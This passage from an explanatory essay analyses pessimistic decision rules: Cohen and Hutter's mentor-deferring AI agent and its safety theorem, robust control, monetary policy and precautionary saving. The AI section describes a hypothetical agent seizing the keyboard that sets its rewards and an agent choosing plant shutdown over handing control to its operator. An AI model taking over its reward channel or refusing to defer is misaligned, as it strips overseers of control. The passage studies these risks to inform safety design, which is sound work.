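The guarantee holds only in the limit and does not bound how badly the agent may do along the way. Cohen and Hutter say that no such bound is possible in general environments, because an environment may contain traps that nobody can escape. The theorem also compares the agent's policy with the mentor's from the agent's current situation, so if the agent has already wrecked the reactor, it need only do as well as the mentor would in a wrecked plant.

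The agent can also do better than its mentor. Cohen and Hutter imagine a mentor who chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives a reward of one half. The agent eventually picks heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Here an event means any condition that a computer could check from the agent's history and its latest action. Suppose that the set of world-models includes everything a program can compute within certain limits on time and memory, that the true environment is among them, and that checking for the event *E* takes a small enough share of the time allowed. Then the probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time by an action of its own is at least

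$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here *w*(μ) is the agent's initial weight on the true environment μ, and *c<sub>E</sub>* is a positive constant that depends on the event. The proof uses a "doom model" that matches the true environment until *E* happens and gives zero reward for ever afterwards. Until *E* happens, no evidence can distinguish the two, so the doom model's weight stays at *c<sub>E</sub>* times the true environment's weight. If β is high enough, the doom model stays in the ambiguity set, and any plan that causes *E* at the next step has a worst-case value of zero. The agent either does something else or, if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, defers. Designers don't have to describe the event in advance or even recognise it when it happens.

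The product *c<sub>E</sub>* *w*(μ) is the doom model's initial weight. If that weight is one in a million, the formula gives 99 per cent safety only when the agent leaves out no more than a hundred-millionth of its total belief. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, which would help by raising the weight on the true environment but wouldn't change *c<sub>E</sub>*. More complicated events generally need a higher β, so no single setting protects equally against all of them.

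The theorem also doesn't cover disasters that the agent merely fails to prevent. If *E* is about to happen whatever anyone does, every action counts as causing it. A sufficiently pessimistic agent then defers, the mentor's action completes *E*, and the theorem still holds. An action that causes harm much later is covered only if "taking an action that will lead to this harm" is itself an event that a program can check within the limits. Cohen points this out in a post introducing the paper on the AI Alignment Forum (michaelcohen, 2020).

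In the same post, he gives an informal argument that he thinks needs a much lower β. Suppose an agent considers two explanations of its rewards. They depend either on whether its operators are satisfied or on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An ordinary agent that believed the second explanation would take over the keyboard if it could. A pessimistic agent that kept both explanations in its set would expect a takeover to leave the operators unsatisfied, so it would give that plan a low value. The argument fails if β is too low for the set to include the first explanation.

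The agent takes too much computation to run except with very simple model sets. Cohen also says it is unclear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for its designers to be confident it was safe. In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah worries that such an agent might always defer and so be useless.

### Does too much pessimism fail gracefully?

Cohen later defended the approach in *Safety cases for Pessimism*. There the adversary is a trained world-model that predicts the lowest rewards it can while still fitting the agent's past data almost as well as the best available model. The agent trains against these predictions. Cohen concedes that if the adversary can find a plausible way for every action to end badly, "the agent can't act". He proposes adding data showing that some courses of action turned out well, making harmful models so complicated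 that a penalty on complexity excludes them, and being pessimistic only about selected questions. If pessimism still hampers the agent too much, he argues, this would be "a graceful failure, rather than a catastrophic one".

This is plausible for the tasks he discusses. In one, an agent must not lie, and in another, a monitor raises an alarm if any of several plausible models indicates that a diamond is missing. Too much pessimism would make the agent say little and the monitor raise false alarms, but people can usually tolerate both.

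The reactor is harder. With β at 0.97, the ambiguity set includes the burst vessel but not the model in which shutdown causes an explosion. Both settings then have a worst-case value of 0, and shutdown has one of 0.4. If the mentor would keep the usual setting, the agent defers about 15 per cent of the time and otherwise shuts the plant down for good. Only when β reaches 0.99 does shutdown look as bad as everything else, which makes the agent defer every time. As pessimism rises, the agent tries something new, then keeps to the usual setting, then takes the drastic action, and only then hands over control. The safety theorem does not prevent the shutdown at 0.97, because the doom model for it is still outside the set. (Cohen and Hutter consider only policies that do not randomise. If the agent could toss a coin between options, as in the urn example, it would not reach a worst-case value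 of exactly zero here.)

Deferring looks safe at the highest setting because several design features keep the agent from treating it as the worst option. The agent never compares its own plans with the worst case for deferring. Its world-models can depend on which action is taken, but not on whether the agent or the mentor chose it, so none can represent handing over control as harmful in itself. The mentor always answers immediately. When every plan has a worst-case value of zero, the agent defers without considering what the mentor will do. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion that a catastrophe probably won't happen also depends on trusting the mentor not to cause one.

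If designers drop these features and treat deferring as one more option, a maximin agent may choose not to defer. Suppose the agent is choosing between handing control to the operator and shutting the plant down, and it cannot rule out that an intruder has stolen the operator's password. If handing control to an intruder is worth 0, and shutdown is worth 0.4 under every model in the agent's set, the agent shuts the plant down. It would do so even if it thought theft very unlikely, as long as its set included a model in which the password was stolen.

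Without a mentor, an agent that finds every plan worthless has nobody to defer to. It can't decline to act either, because leaving a reactor's valves alone has consequences, and an aircraft's autopilot can't stop in mid-air. If the agent considers hypotheses in which nothing helps, every plan has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter break ties arbitrarily, so the agent could then choose any plan. Maximin gives it no reason to prefer a harmless plan, so whether it chooses one depends on how its designers break the tie.

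## Stronger or weaker corrections in robust control

Many agents, such as pilots, furnace operators and central banks, act all the time and must decide how strongly to correct a drift off target. A pessimist might correct weakly for fear of making things worse, or strongly for fear of what happens if the drift continues. Economists have argued about this since the 1960s, mostly about interest rates, and the answer again depends on what the agent is uncertain about.

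### When the lever itself is uncertain

Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, made the classic case for pushing gently. He considered a policymaker who wants some quantity, such as inflation, to hit a target. A gap of size *x* has opened up, the policymaker applies a correction *r*, and the gap that remains is

$$y=x-kr$$

The *multiplier* *k* is the effect of each unit of correction, and the loss is *y*². A policymaker who knows that *k* is 1 sets *r* equal to *x* and closes the gap.

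Suppose instead that the policymaker knows only that *k* has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5. For a gap of 1, the expected loss is (1 − *r*)² + 0.5*r*². A full correction gives an expected loss of 0.5 and no correction gives 1. The best choice is a correction of 0.67, which brings the loss down to 0.33. If the multiplier has mean *k̄* and variance σ², the best correction is

$$r=\frac{x}{\bar k+\sigma^2/\bar k}$$

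A larger correction magnifies any error in the multiplier, so the policymaker accepts missing the target slightly on average to make the outcome less variable. Uncertainty about other influences on inflation doesn't affect the choice, because it adds the same amount to the expected loss whatever the correction. Economists call the weaker response *attenuation*. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* extends the argument to many periods and concludes that the policymaker should adjust gradually.

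Brainard's policymaker faces risk, with known probabilities for the multiplier *k*. Barlevy (2009), in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, replaced this with ambiguity by giving the policymaker only a range for *k*. Suppose *k* may lie anywhere between 0.3 and 1.7, about one standard deviation either side of 1 in the example above. With Brainard's correction of 0.67, a multiplier of 0.3 would leave a gap of 0.8, while a multiplier of 1.7 would overshoot by only 0.13. The maximin policymaker therefore raises the correction to 1, where either extreme leaves an error of 0.7. In general, if the policymaker is sure that *k* is positive, the maximin correction is the gap divided by the midpoint of the range. When the range is symmetric around 1, the correction equals the full gap, so Brainard's attenuation disappears.

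The reason is that the adversary's best strategy against a correction of 1 is to make the multiplier 0.3 with a probability of 85 per cent and 1.7 with a probability of 15 per cent. A policymaker who believed this would expect an average multiplier of 0.51. If the multiplier were certain to be 0.51, the best correction would be nearly 2, but the wide spread of possible multipliers brings it back to 1. Barlevy reports that the economist Christopher Sims suggested policymakers work out which beliefs would justify a robust policy and then ask whether those beliefs seem sensible. In this example, someone whose best guess for the multiplier is 1 may find it hard to accept an 85 per cent chance that it is only 0.3.

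The correction changes when the range is lopsided. If *k* lies between 0.3 and 1.3, the policymaker mainly fears that the lever is weak and sets the correction at 1.25. If *k* lies between 0.7 and 1.7, the policymaker mainly fears overshooting and lowers the correction to 0.83.

If the policymaker cannot rule out that the correction works backwards, the best response is to do nothing. When the multiplier can range from 0.01 to 1.99, a full correction has a worst-case loss of 0.98, which just beats the loss of 1 from doing nothing. If the range widens slightly, to between −0.01 and 2.01, the worst-case loss from a full correction rises to 1.02 and the policymaker stops correcting altogether, even though a full correction would still do far better if the multiplier were anywhere near 1. Barlevy thinks this gives the method "a certain tail-wagging-the-dog aspect". Like the investor who owns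 no shares, the policymaker does nothing because it is the only choice whose result doesn't depend on the unknown number.

### A regulator that distrusts its forecast

Now suppose that a controller knows exactly what its corrections do but distrusts its forecast of everything else. Let *x* be the distance between a room's temperature and its target, *u* the heating or cooling that the controller applies, and *w* a disturbance that the adversary chooses. At each step

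$$x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t+w_t$$

The controller tries to minimise, and the adversary to maximise, the total

$$\sum_t\left(x_t^2+u_t^2-\theta w_t^2\right)$$

The adversary faces a penalty of θ for each unit of squared disturbance, and a low θ again means little trust in the model. This is closely related to the multiplier form described earlier, because shifting the mean of normally distributed disturbances has a relative entropy proportional to the square of the shift. Giordani and Söderlind describe how to solve the general problem with many states and controls. The one-dimensional case needs only a little algebra.

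Suppose that the worst-case future cost from state *x* is *Px*², where *P* is a number still to be found. After the controller acts, a distance *z* = *x* + *u* remains. The adversary chooses *w* to maximise *P*(*z* + *w*)² − θ*w*², which gives

$$w=\frac{P}{\theta-P}\,z$$

as long as θ is greater than *P*. The remaining distance then costs *Mz*², where *M* = θ*P*/(θ − *P*). Without the adversary it would cost only *Pz*². The controller minimises *u*² + *M*(*x* + *u*)² by setting *u* = −*Kx*, with *K* = *M*/(1 + *M*). The number *K* is the *feedback gain*, the fraction of the distance that the controller tries to remove at each step. Substituting back gives *P* = 1 + *K*, and the whole problem reduces to

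$$K(1+K)=\frac{\theta}{\theta-1}$$

The right-hand side rises as θ falls, so more distrust always makes this controller push harder. For several values of θ, the table gives the gain, the total cost of starting at a distance of 1 with no disturbance, and the distance at which the room would settle if something pushed it by 1 at every step.

| Adversary's price θ | Gain *K* | Cost with no disturbance | Distance under a constant push of 1 |
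|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.618 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 5 | 0.725 | 1.65 | 1.38 |
| 3 | 0.823 | 1.73 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Controllers often include this kind of protection because a little of it worsens performance only slightly. At θ = 5, the controller performs about 2 per cent worse than the ordinary regulator if its forecast was right, but a constant push leaves the room 15 per cent closer to its target. At θ = 2, it performs 24 per cent worse if the forecast was right.

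The controller makes larger corrections because the penalty for a correction is known exactly, while the effect of leaving some distance uncorrected is uncertain. The adversary's push is proportional to that remaining distance. At θ = 5, the push is 0.145 times the current state, as if a room's temperature drifted 14.5 per cent further from its target at each step when nobody corrected it. In Brainard's problem, by contrast, the uncertainty grows with the size of the correction, which gives the controller a reason to correct less.

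The gain cannot rise indefinitely. At a gain of 1 the controller removes the whole distance at every step, so the next state is simply the latest disturbance *w*. That disturbance costs *w*² as a distance and another *w*² to correct, for a total of 2*w*². If θ, the adversary's penalty per unit of squared disturbance, is below 2, every disturbance adds more to the cost than the penalty subtracts, so the adversary can raise the total without limit. At any other gain, some sequence of disturbances costs the controller more than 2 per unit. So when θ is below 2, the worst-case cost is infinite whatever the controller does, and the worst case no longer gives it a reason to prefer one gain to another.

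The ordinary regulator breaks down sooner as θ falls. With a gain of 0.618, a constant push of 1 adds about 3.62 per step to the loss, so the worst-case loss is infinite for any θ below that, including θ = 3. Giordani and Söderlind note that researchers rarely meet this problem if they choose θ based on how easily someone with the available data could mistake the worst-case model for the reference model. By that test, a θ low enough to cause the breakdown usually implies more distrust than the data justify.

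### Central banks that respond more strongly

Most of the evidence about real applications comes from calculations with models of monetary policy. Central banks raise interest rates when inflation is too high or when output is above its normal level, a difference called the *output gap*. A *Taylor rule* specifies how many percentage points the bank adds to the interest rate for each point of inflation and for each point of the output gap. The economist John Taylor's original 1993 rule used 1.5 and 0.5.

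Giannoni (2002), in *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?*, used a model in which people look ahead when they spend and set prices. The central bank is unsure how strongly spending reacts to interest rates and how strongly prices react to the output gap. Each of these two slopes can lie anywhere in its 95 per cent confidence interval. If the bank keeps its response to the output gap at 0.5, its best response to inflation is 2.2 when it trusts the estimates and 8.3 when it plans for the worst case.

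In this model, demand shocks change the interest rate that would keep output at its normal level. The bank could cancel such a shock by moving its own rate by the same amount, but it also dislikes volatile interest rates, so it normally offsets only part of the shock. In the worst case, spending and prices both react strongly, so a partly offset shock does more damage and the bank offsets more of it. If shocks last long enough, the slopes that make up the worst case change, but Giannoni proved that the bank's interest rate still responds at least as strongly as before. He describes the bank as more cautious than Brainard's policymaker because it cares so much about bad outcomes, and in his model that kind of caution calls for a bigger response.

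The robust rule raises the bank's response to each point of inflation from 2.2 to 8.3, but the change in policy is smaller than this suggests because there is much less inflation to respond to. If the reference model is correct, the robust rule raises the variance of the interest rate by about 41 per cent and cuts the variances of inflation and the output gap by about two thirds. It raises the bank's loss by 8 per cent in that case, from 2.28 to 2.46, and lowers it by 8 per cent in the worst case, from 3.30 to 3.02.

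In *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model*, Onatski and Stock (2002) started from two equations, estimated by other economists on quarterly US data, in which inflation and output depend on their own past values. They considered several ways the equations could be wrong.

| What the bank distrusts | Response to inflation | Response to output gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.71 | 1.58 |
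| Shocks and model errors together, judged by squared losses | 6.42 | 2.75 |
| Shocks and model errors together, judged by the largest single miss | 4.80 | 3.33 |
| All the model's dynamics, with errors that may change over time | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Only the links between inflation, output and interest rates, with errors that may change over time | 3.0 | 1.73 |
| All the model's dynamics, with errors that stay fixed | Falls towards 1 | About 1.6 |

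The response of 6.42 comes from the rule with the lowest possible θ in the family that the regulator illustrates. Onatski and Stock have doubts about such rules because an adversary that controls the shocks can create the worst case without any error in the model. They prefer to let every part of the model's dynamics vary over time, which raises the response to inflation by less than a fifth. When the errors stay fixed, the most robust response to inflation is weaker than the ordinary one. For the last three rows, they could not compute the rule with the smallest worst-case loss, so they looked for the rule that keeps the economy stable under the largest errors. Those rows use a slightly different criterion from the ones above them.

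They conclude that robust rules are more aggressive in most cases but not all. In a simpler version of the model, they prove that if the bank doubts only how strongly the output gap moves inflation, every ordinary optimal rule is already as robust as any rule can be. They suggest that aggressive rules come from the bank's fear that the economy is unstable when left alone and barely responds to interest rates, so the bank would have to change rates sharply to have any effect. Allowing for errors in the data made their most aggressive rules only slightly milder.

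Giannoni (2006), in *Robust Optimal Policy in a Forward-Looking Model with Parameter and Shock Uncertainty*, allowed for several kinds of shock and for uncertainty about how long they last. He again found a stronger response to inflation, to changes in the output gap and to past interest rates, although the result depends on how the shocks affect the economy. He also described a model by Onatski in which robust rules respond more to the output gap and less to inflation. Giannoni thought the literature had no clear general answer.

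### Why the results split

Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, notes that early studies of robust monetary policy tended to recommend stronger responses, and that some readers took this as a general property of planning for the worst. He argues that the result came from the environments those studies modelled. A planner responds more strongly when too little correction could do more harm than too much, and more weakly when the reverse is true. This holds whether or not the planner uses probabilities.

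He illustrates this with a policymaker who doesn't know how persistent shocks are. Each period's shock is ρ times the previous one plus some new noise, and the policymaker corrects in advance by a fixed fraction *a* of the last shock. Suppose ρ may lie anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9. A policymaker who was sure that it was 0.7 would set *a* at 0.7. If ρ is really 0.9, this undercorrects by 0.2 of the last shock, and if ρ is 0.5, it overcorrects by the same fraction. But shocks build on one another and grow much larger when ρ is high, so undercorrecting does about four times as much damage. The maximin choice is to raise *a* to about 0.77.

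A policymaker who gave ρ equal odds of being 0.5 or 0.9 and minimised the average loss would go further still and set *a* at about 0.82. The worst-case planner is more moderate here, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that worst-case planning causes aggressive policy.

In Barlevy's other example, a central bank faces a trade-off after a price shock of 1. It can bring inflation π down only by pushing output *y* below its normal level, so that π = λ*y* + 1, and it dislikes squared deviations of either one equally. If the bank is sure that λ is 1, it accepts inflation of 0.5 and an output gap of −0.5. If λ could be as low as 0.5, cutting inflation might require a much larger fall in output, so the bank plans for that case and accepts inflation of 0.8. Whether we call this policy stronger or weaker depends on whether we look at output, which it protects more, or inflation, which it fights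 less. Giannoni's central bank makes a similar trade-off, accepting more movement in interest rates to keep inflation and output steady.

Onatski and Williams tried to estimate the uncertainty in a small model of the US economy instead of assuming it. They included uncertainty about the model's parameters, the persistence of its shocks and the quality of the data available when policymakers decide. Their results suggest that earlier rules were aggressive because researchers had put too much weight on uncertainty about slow, long-lasting movements in the economy. In the regulator example, a constant push leaves the room 1/*K* away from its target, so a weak correction works particularly badly against a disturbance that doesn't go away. Researchers who include such disturbances in the ambiguity set will therefore tend to find strong corrections, and the case for a strong correction weakens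 if they can use the data to exclude some of these disturbances.

### Pushing harder without reaching further

In all of these models, the agent has a fixed set of actions, and distrust changes only how strongly it uses them. A strong correction is therefore different from an attempt to take control, though it can look like one. A central bank with an inflation response of 8.3 has the same powers as one with a response of 2.2, and both act by setting the interest rate. Neither can buy up firms to stop them raising prices, because the model doesn't include that option.

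The regulator's correction is also proportional to the current distance from the target. If the room is at the right temperature, the controller does nothing, however much error it allows for in its forecast. The factory in the opening example, by contrast, would buy its supplier while deliveries were still arriving on time, because something might go wrong later. A household that distrusts its income forecast also acts early, by saving more before it needs the money. The regulator can't do this because it has nowhere to store anything.

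Distrust does make the regulator use more of the resources it already has. Starting at a distance of 1, with no disturbance, the ordinary regulator's squared corrections add up to 0.45, compared with 1 for the pessimistic controller at θ = 2. If corrections use fuel or money, the pessimistic controller will use more of it. Even so, its gain never exceeds 1, so it never tries to correct by more than the current distance.

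To find out whether a pessimist would seek wider control, a modeller would have to add an action that changes the equations themselves, such as insulating the room so that outside temperatures matter less. The agent would then face the same comparison as with the two tanks.

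## Stockpiling: precautionary saving under ambiguity

Unlike the temperature regulator, a household with a savings account can prepare before anything goes wrong. Economists have long studied how much such a household saves when it knows the odds of a bad year, and more recently when it doesn't.

### Saving against a known risk

Suppose a household earns 100 this year and will earn either 50 or 150 next year, at even odds. It cares equally about the two years, and its savings earn no interest. Its utility is the logarithm of what it spends, so it saves the amount *s* that maximises

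$$\ln(100-s)+\tfrac12\ln(50+s)+\tfrac12\ln(150+s)$$

The household saves about 11.2. If next year's income were certain to be 100, the household would save nothing, so the whole 11.2 is *precautionary saving*.

Risk aversion alone does not produce precautionary saving. Under log utility, an extra unit of spending is worth 1/*c* to a household that already spends *c*. If the household has saved nothing, a unit is worth 1/100 today. Next year it is worth 1/50 if income is low and 1/150 if income is high, which averages 1/75, so the household gains by saving. The average is above 1/100 because the curve 1/*c* gets steeper as spending falls. A household with quadratic utility also dislikes risk, but for it the value of an extra unit falls along a straight line. The average value next year therefore equals the value today, and the household saves nothing.

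A household is *prudent* if this curve bends the way 1/*c* does, that is, if the third derivative of its utility function is positive. Kimball (1990), in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, measured prudence as −*u*‴/*u*″, by analogy with the standard measure of risk aversion, −*u*″/*u*′. For log utility, prudence is 2/*c*. A small risk to later income has about the same effect on saving as a sure loss equal to half the variance times prudence. In the example, the variance is 2,500 and prudence is 0.02, so the equivalent loss is 25. A household expecting that loss would save 12.5, a little more than the exact answer because the risk here is not small.

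### Saving when the odds are unknown

Now suppose the household knows only that the chance of the low income is between 30 and 70 per cent. However much it saves, the worst case is a 70 per cent chance, so a maximin household plans for that and saves about 17.6.

Under that model, the household's expected income next year is 80. A household that was sure of earning 80 would save 10, to spend the same amount in both years. The lower forecast therefore accounts for 10 of the 17.6 saved, and prudence for the other 7.6. Prudence accounted for 11.2 at even odds. It matters less under ambiguity because income is slightly less spread out at 70 per cent than at 50 (the variance falls to 2,100) and the unlikely outcome is now the good one. All of the extra saving comes from the lower forecast, and a household with quadratic utility would go from saving nothing to saving 10.

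The household may instead be confident about its average income but unsure of the spread. Suppose its best guess is that income will be 25 above or below 100, but it cannot rule out 50 above or below. Planning for the wider spread raises its saving from 3.0 to 11.2 with log utility, but with quadratic utility it saves nothing in either case. Doubt about the spread therefore affects only a prudent household, whereas any household that wants to spread its spending over time is affected by doubt about the average.

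In this two-year example, saving also has a ceiling of 50, which a household reaches when it cannot rule out a certain loss of all next year's income. The ceiling is higher if the bad times might last longer. A household that cannot rule out ten years without income saves 91 of its 100.

The multiplier form of pessimism gives a similar answer. With θ set at 1, the adversary raises the chance of the low income from 50 to 75 per cent if the household saves nothing, but only to about 71 per cent if it saves 18, the amount it chooses. Savings reduce what the adversary can gain by changing the odds, as insurance did for the plant, so having a reserve can weaken an agent's reason to add to it.

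### Distrust that looks like patience

In the *permanent-income model*, a standard account of saving over a lifetime, a household spends about what it could afford to spend forever. *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* (Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini, 1999) adds an adversary that can lower the average of the household's income shocks. QuantEcon's online lecture *Robust Consumption Smoothing and Precautionary Savings* reproduces the model and its main results.

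The household has quadratic utility, so prudence does not affect its saving. It wants to spend *b* in every period, and its loss from spending *c* is (*b* − *c*)². It discounts next period's losses by a factor β, and its savings grow by a factor *R* = 1/β, so its impatience exactly offsets the interest it earns. The adversary incurs a penalty of θ for each unit of squared distortion, as in the regulator example.

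The model without habits is simple enough to solve by hand, because it is another regulator. Let *D* be the household's *shortfall*, meaning the extra lifetime wealth that it would need to spend *b* for ever. The household spends *kD* less than *b* in each period, where

$$k=\frac{1-\beta}{1-\beta e^2/\theta}$$

and *e* is the standard deviation of the news that it receives each period about its lifetime income. In QuantEcon's example β is 0.95 and *e*² is about 9.1. A household that trusts its model goes without 5 per cent of the shortfall each period and expects the shortfall to stay the same. At θ = 20 the household goes without 8.8 per cent. If its reference model is right after all, its shortfall shrinks by about 4 per cent a period as its savings build up. As with the regulator, there is a point beyond which no plan has a finite worst case, and the household reaches it when θ falls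 to *e*².

Almost all of *e*² comes from lasting changes in income. In QuantEcon's example, the temporary shocks are twice as large as the permanent ones, but a permanent loss of 0.15 a period costs the household 3 over its lifetime, while a temporary loss of 0.30 costs only 0.30. The household can absorb temporary losses by drawing on its savings, so the adversary concentrates on slow, persistent declines. Similarly, in the central banks' problem, doubts about long-lasting movements produced the strongest responses.

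An observer could easily mistake this household's distrust for patience. QuantEcon gives a theorem that a trusting household with a higher discount factor would choose exactly the same spending. Hansen and colleagues are better known for the reverse theorem, which matches a trusting household to a distrustful one with a lower discount factor. At θ = 20, a distrustful household with a discount factor of 0.928 behaves exactly like a trusting one with a discount factor of 0.95. Some economists therefore call distrust equivalent to *impatience*, meaning that a distrustful household has to be less patient than a trusting one to save the same amount.

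Hansen and colleagues estimated their model on American consumption and investment from 1970 to 1996 and found a discount factor of 0.997 a quarter. The theorem implies that less patient households that distrust their forecasts would fit the same data equally well. According to QuantEcon's lecture *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, asset prices can distinguish the two explanations, because a household that fears its model is wrong demands more compensation for holding risky assets.

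Data also limit how much distrust is reasonable, as they did for the regulator. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a fear is plausible if a statistician choosing between the worst-case model and the reference model would be wrong at least 20 per cent of the time. At one moderate level of distrust, QuantEcon calculates an error rate of 33 per cent with ten years of quarterly data and 2 per cent with forty years. A household that has watched its income for long enough should therefore drop that fear and the saving that goes with it.

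### When ambiguity does not raise saving

Other economists have asked how general these results are, mostly using the smooth model, in which the function φ describes the household's attitude to ambiguity. Osaki and Schlesinger (2014), in *Precautionary Saving and Ambiguity*, apply it to two periods. The household maximises

$$u(w-s)+\varphi^{-1}\Big(\sum_i q_i\,\varphi\big(\mathbb{E}_i\,u(\tilde w+s)\big)\Big)$$

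where *w* is income now, *w̃* is uncertain income later, and *q<sub>i</sub>* is the weight on model *i*. They find that ambiguity aversion affects saving in two ways. It makes the household give more weight to the models in which it does badly, which raises saving if an extra unit of money is also worth most in those models. It also changes how much the later period matters as a whole.

Whether that other effect raises or lowers saving depends on how the household's aversion to ambiguity, −φ″/φ′, changes as the household becomes better off. If this aversion falls, saving has an extra benefit, because a household with savings minds the ambiguity less. If it rises, saving makes the ambiguity more unpleasant. If it stays constant, as under the multiplier form, this effect disappears and only the extra weight on bad models remains. Osaki and Schlesinger conclude that ambiguity raises saving when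 this aversion is constant or falling, if the household is prudent and the models can be ranked from better to worse in a suitable sense. With constant aversion, a household that is more averse to ambiguity also saves more.

When ambiguity aversion rises with expected utility, saving can go either way. Suppose a household with quadratic utility wants to spend 200 a year, earns 100 now, and thinks that next year's income is equally likely to be a certain 100 or an even gamble between 50 and 150. If φ(*z*) = −*z*², it borrows about 0.3. The effect is tiny, and Osaki and Schlesinger show that with the same φ the household always saves more if its utility is exponential, which is prudent.

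The ranking condition matters for maximin as well. Suppose a household with log utility believes it faces the even gamble between 50 and 150 but cannot rule out a certain income of 80. The certain 80 gives lower utility, so a maximin household plans for it and saves 10, less than the 11.2 it would save based on its best guess alone. The gamble is better on average, but it includes a possible income of 50, which the maximin household no longer prepares for.

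Berger (2014), in *Precautionary saving and the notion of ambiguity prudence*, gives simple conditions for extra saving and links them to a property he calls ambiguity prudence. Osaki and Schlesinger use the same term for a φ whose third derivative is positive, and show that this does not guarantee extra saving even when the household is also prudent towards risk. Johannes Gierlinger and Christian Gollier studied how heavily a society should discount the future. According to Osaki and Schlesinger, they found essentially the same two effects. They also argued that aversion to ambiguity should normally fall as people become better off. If they are right, cases where extra saving is not guaranteed are unusual.

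These results compare an ambiguity-averse household with one that ignores ambiguity. Kajii and Xue (2017), in *Precautionary Saving with Changing Income Ambiguity*, find that saving rises when already ambiguous income becomes more ambiguous, provided the possible risks satisfy a further condition. Suen (2022) compares saving under ambiguity with saving when future income is certain. He finds three sets of conditions under which ambiguity raises saving. These conditions also involve the household's willingness to shift spending between years.

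The households discussed so far all expect to be alive to spend what they save. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2015), in *A Life-Cycle Model with Ambiguous Survival Beliefs*, note that young people tend to underestimate their chances of survival and old people to overestimate them. In their model, people with ambiguous beliefs about survival save too little when young and hold more wealth in old age than people who know the true chances. The young save less because they doubt they will live to spend the money. Old people's optimism causes part of this pattern, so worst-case planning alone does not explain it.

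### Savings that may lose their value

Money can lose value in a bank, and stored food can rot. Suppose a household knows it will earn 100 now and nothing later, but cannot rule out losing 36 per cent of whatever it saves. If it were sure its savings would keep their value, it would save 50. If it plans for the 36 per cent loss, it saves 39 if its utility is the square root of spending, 50 if its utility is logarithmic, and about 56 if its utility is −1/*c*, where *c* is spending.

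Each unit saved buys less later, which makes saving less worthwhile but also means the household must save more to reach any given level of later spending. On balance it saves more if its utility curves more sharply than the logarithm, because such a household suffers badly when later spending is low. With log utility the two effects cancel exactly.

The two effects no longer cancel if the household has other income later. In the earlier example, with log utility and an income of 50 or 150 next year, the household already has something to live on, so a poor return mainly discourages it from saving.

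| What the household doubts | Amount saved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.2 |
| Its income (the chance of 50 may be as high as 70%) | 17.6 |
| Its savings (they may lose up to 20%) | 2.8 |
| Both | 10.2 |

A household that distrusts both its income and its savings saves slightly less than one that trusts both. If it doubted only its savings and thought they might lose a quarter of their value, it would save nothing. The comparison between the two tanks applies here too, because saving moves resources from a present the household understands into a store it may not understand.

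### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem" (2009), which came out of work on catastrophic climate change, describes a case in which willingness to prepare has no upper limit. People in his model must estimate from limited data how variable their consumption growth is, so very large losses remain more likely than a bell curve would suggest. Such a distribution has a *fat tail*. If an extra unit of consumption also becomes enormously valuable as consumption nears zero, its expected value can be infinite. People would then give up any amount today for one extra guaranteed unit later.

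This can happen in a simple invented model. Suppose later consumption will equal today's with probability one half, half of today's with probability one quarter, a quarter of today's with probability one eighth, and so on. Under log utility, each further halving doubles the value of an extra unit and halves the probability, so every possibility adds the same amount to the expected value of that unit. The expected value is therefore infinite, although the chance of ten or more halvings is only about one in a thousand.

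Critics, including William Nordhaus and Robert Pindyck, pointed out that the result needs both the fat tail and a value of extra consumption that rises without limit as consumption falls toward zero. Weitzman was aware of the second condition, and showed that if the worst outcomes are limited, willingness to pay grows without bound as the limit is relaxed. In the halving model, suppose consumption cannot fall by more than ten halvings, to about a thousandth of its present level. People with log utility would then give up 6 units today for one certain unit later, and allowing twenty halvings raises this only to 11. With utility −1/*c*, the figures are about 1,500 and 1.6 million. A thinner tail also removes the problem. If each further halving has one chance in five instead of one in two, people with utility −1/*c* would give up 4 units, even with no limit on the number of halvings.

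An infinite price for one more unit also does not mean people would give up everything. A household with log utility that earns 100 now and faces the original halving risk to its later income saves about 26. The first unit of savings is worth any price, but once the household has a reserve, its later spending can't fall below that reserve, so further units have only finite value. The reserve gives this protection only if it survives the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would shrink savings by the same proportion as income, the household with log utility saves nothing. With utility −1/*c*, every plan is then worth minus infinity, so the household has no reason to choose one amount over another. Bounded utility avoids this tie because no plan can be infinitely bad.

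### When a reserve grows without limit

An agent that keeps saving may stop adding to its reserve after many years. The household in Hansen and colleagues' model stops because it can reach a level of spending, *b*, that it does not want to exceed. The gap between its spending and *b* shrinks towards zero, and its wealth then fluctuates around the amount that pays for *b* for ever.

An agent that always wants more can also stop accumulating wealth if it is impatient enough. Carroll's theory of *buffer-stock saving* describes a household that aims for a target level of wealth, and gives the conditions on impatience under which its wealth stabilizes. Roughly, if the household's discount factor times the return on savings is below one, it spends down any large fortune, but the fear of losing its income keeps it from spending all its savings.

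Distrust of income raises a household's savings target but does not remove it. Suppose a household with log utility and a discount factor of 0.95 earns 100 every year, and its savings reliably return 4 per cent. It cannot rule out that it will never earn anything again, so each year it spends 5 per cent of its wealth, as if its savings had to last for ever. Without income, its wealth would shrink by 1.2 per cent a year. Because the income keeps arriving, its wealth grows until that 1.2 per cent equals 100, which happens at about 8,300, or 83 years' income. A household with the same impatience and a firm belief in its income would hold no reserve. If savings returned 6 per cent instead, the distrustful household's wealth would never stop growing.

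The reserve is so large partly because the household, like the plant's agent, never shrinks its ambiguity set. If it shrank the set after years of steady pay, it would gradually spend more.

Doubt about the return on savings can remove the ceiling. The next table shows how wealth changes each year for a household that lives only on its wealth, with the same discount factor of 0.95. Savings actually return 4 per cent a year, but a distrustful household cannot rule out a return of zero.

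| Utility | Trusts the 4% return | Cannot rule out a return of zero |
|---|---|---|
| √*c* | −2.4% | −6.1% |
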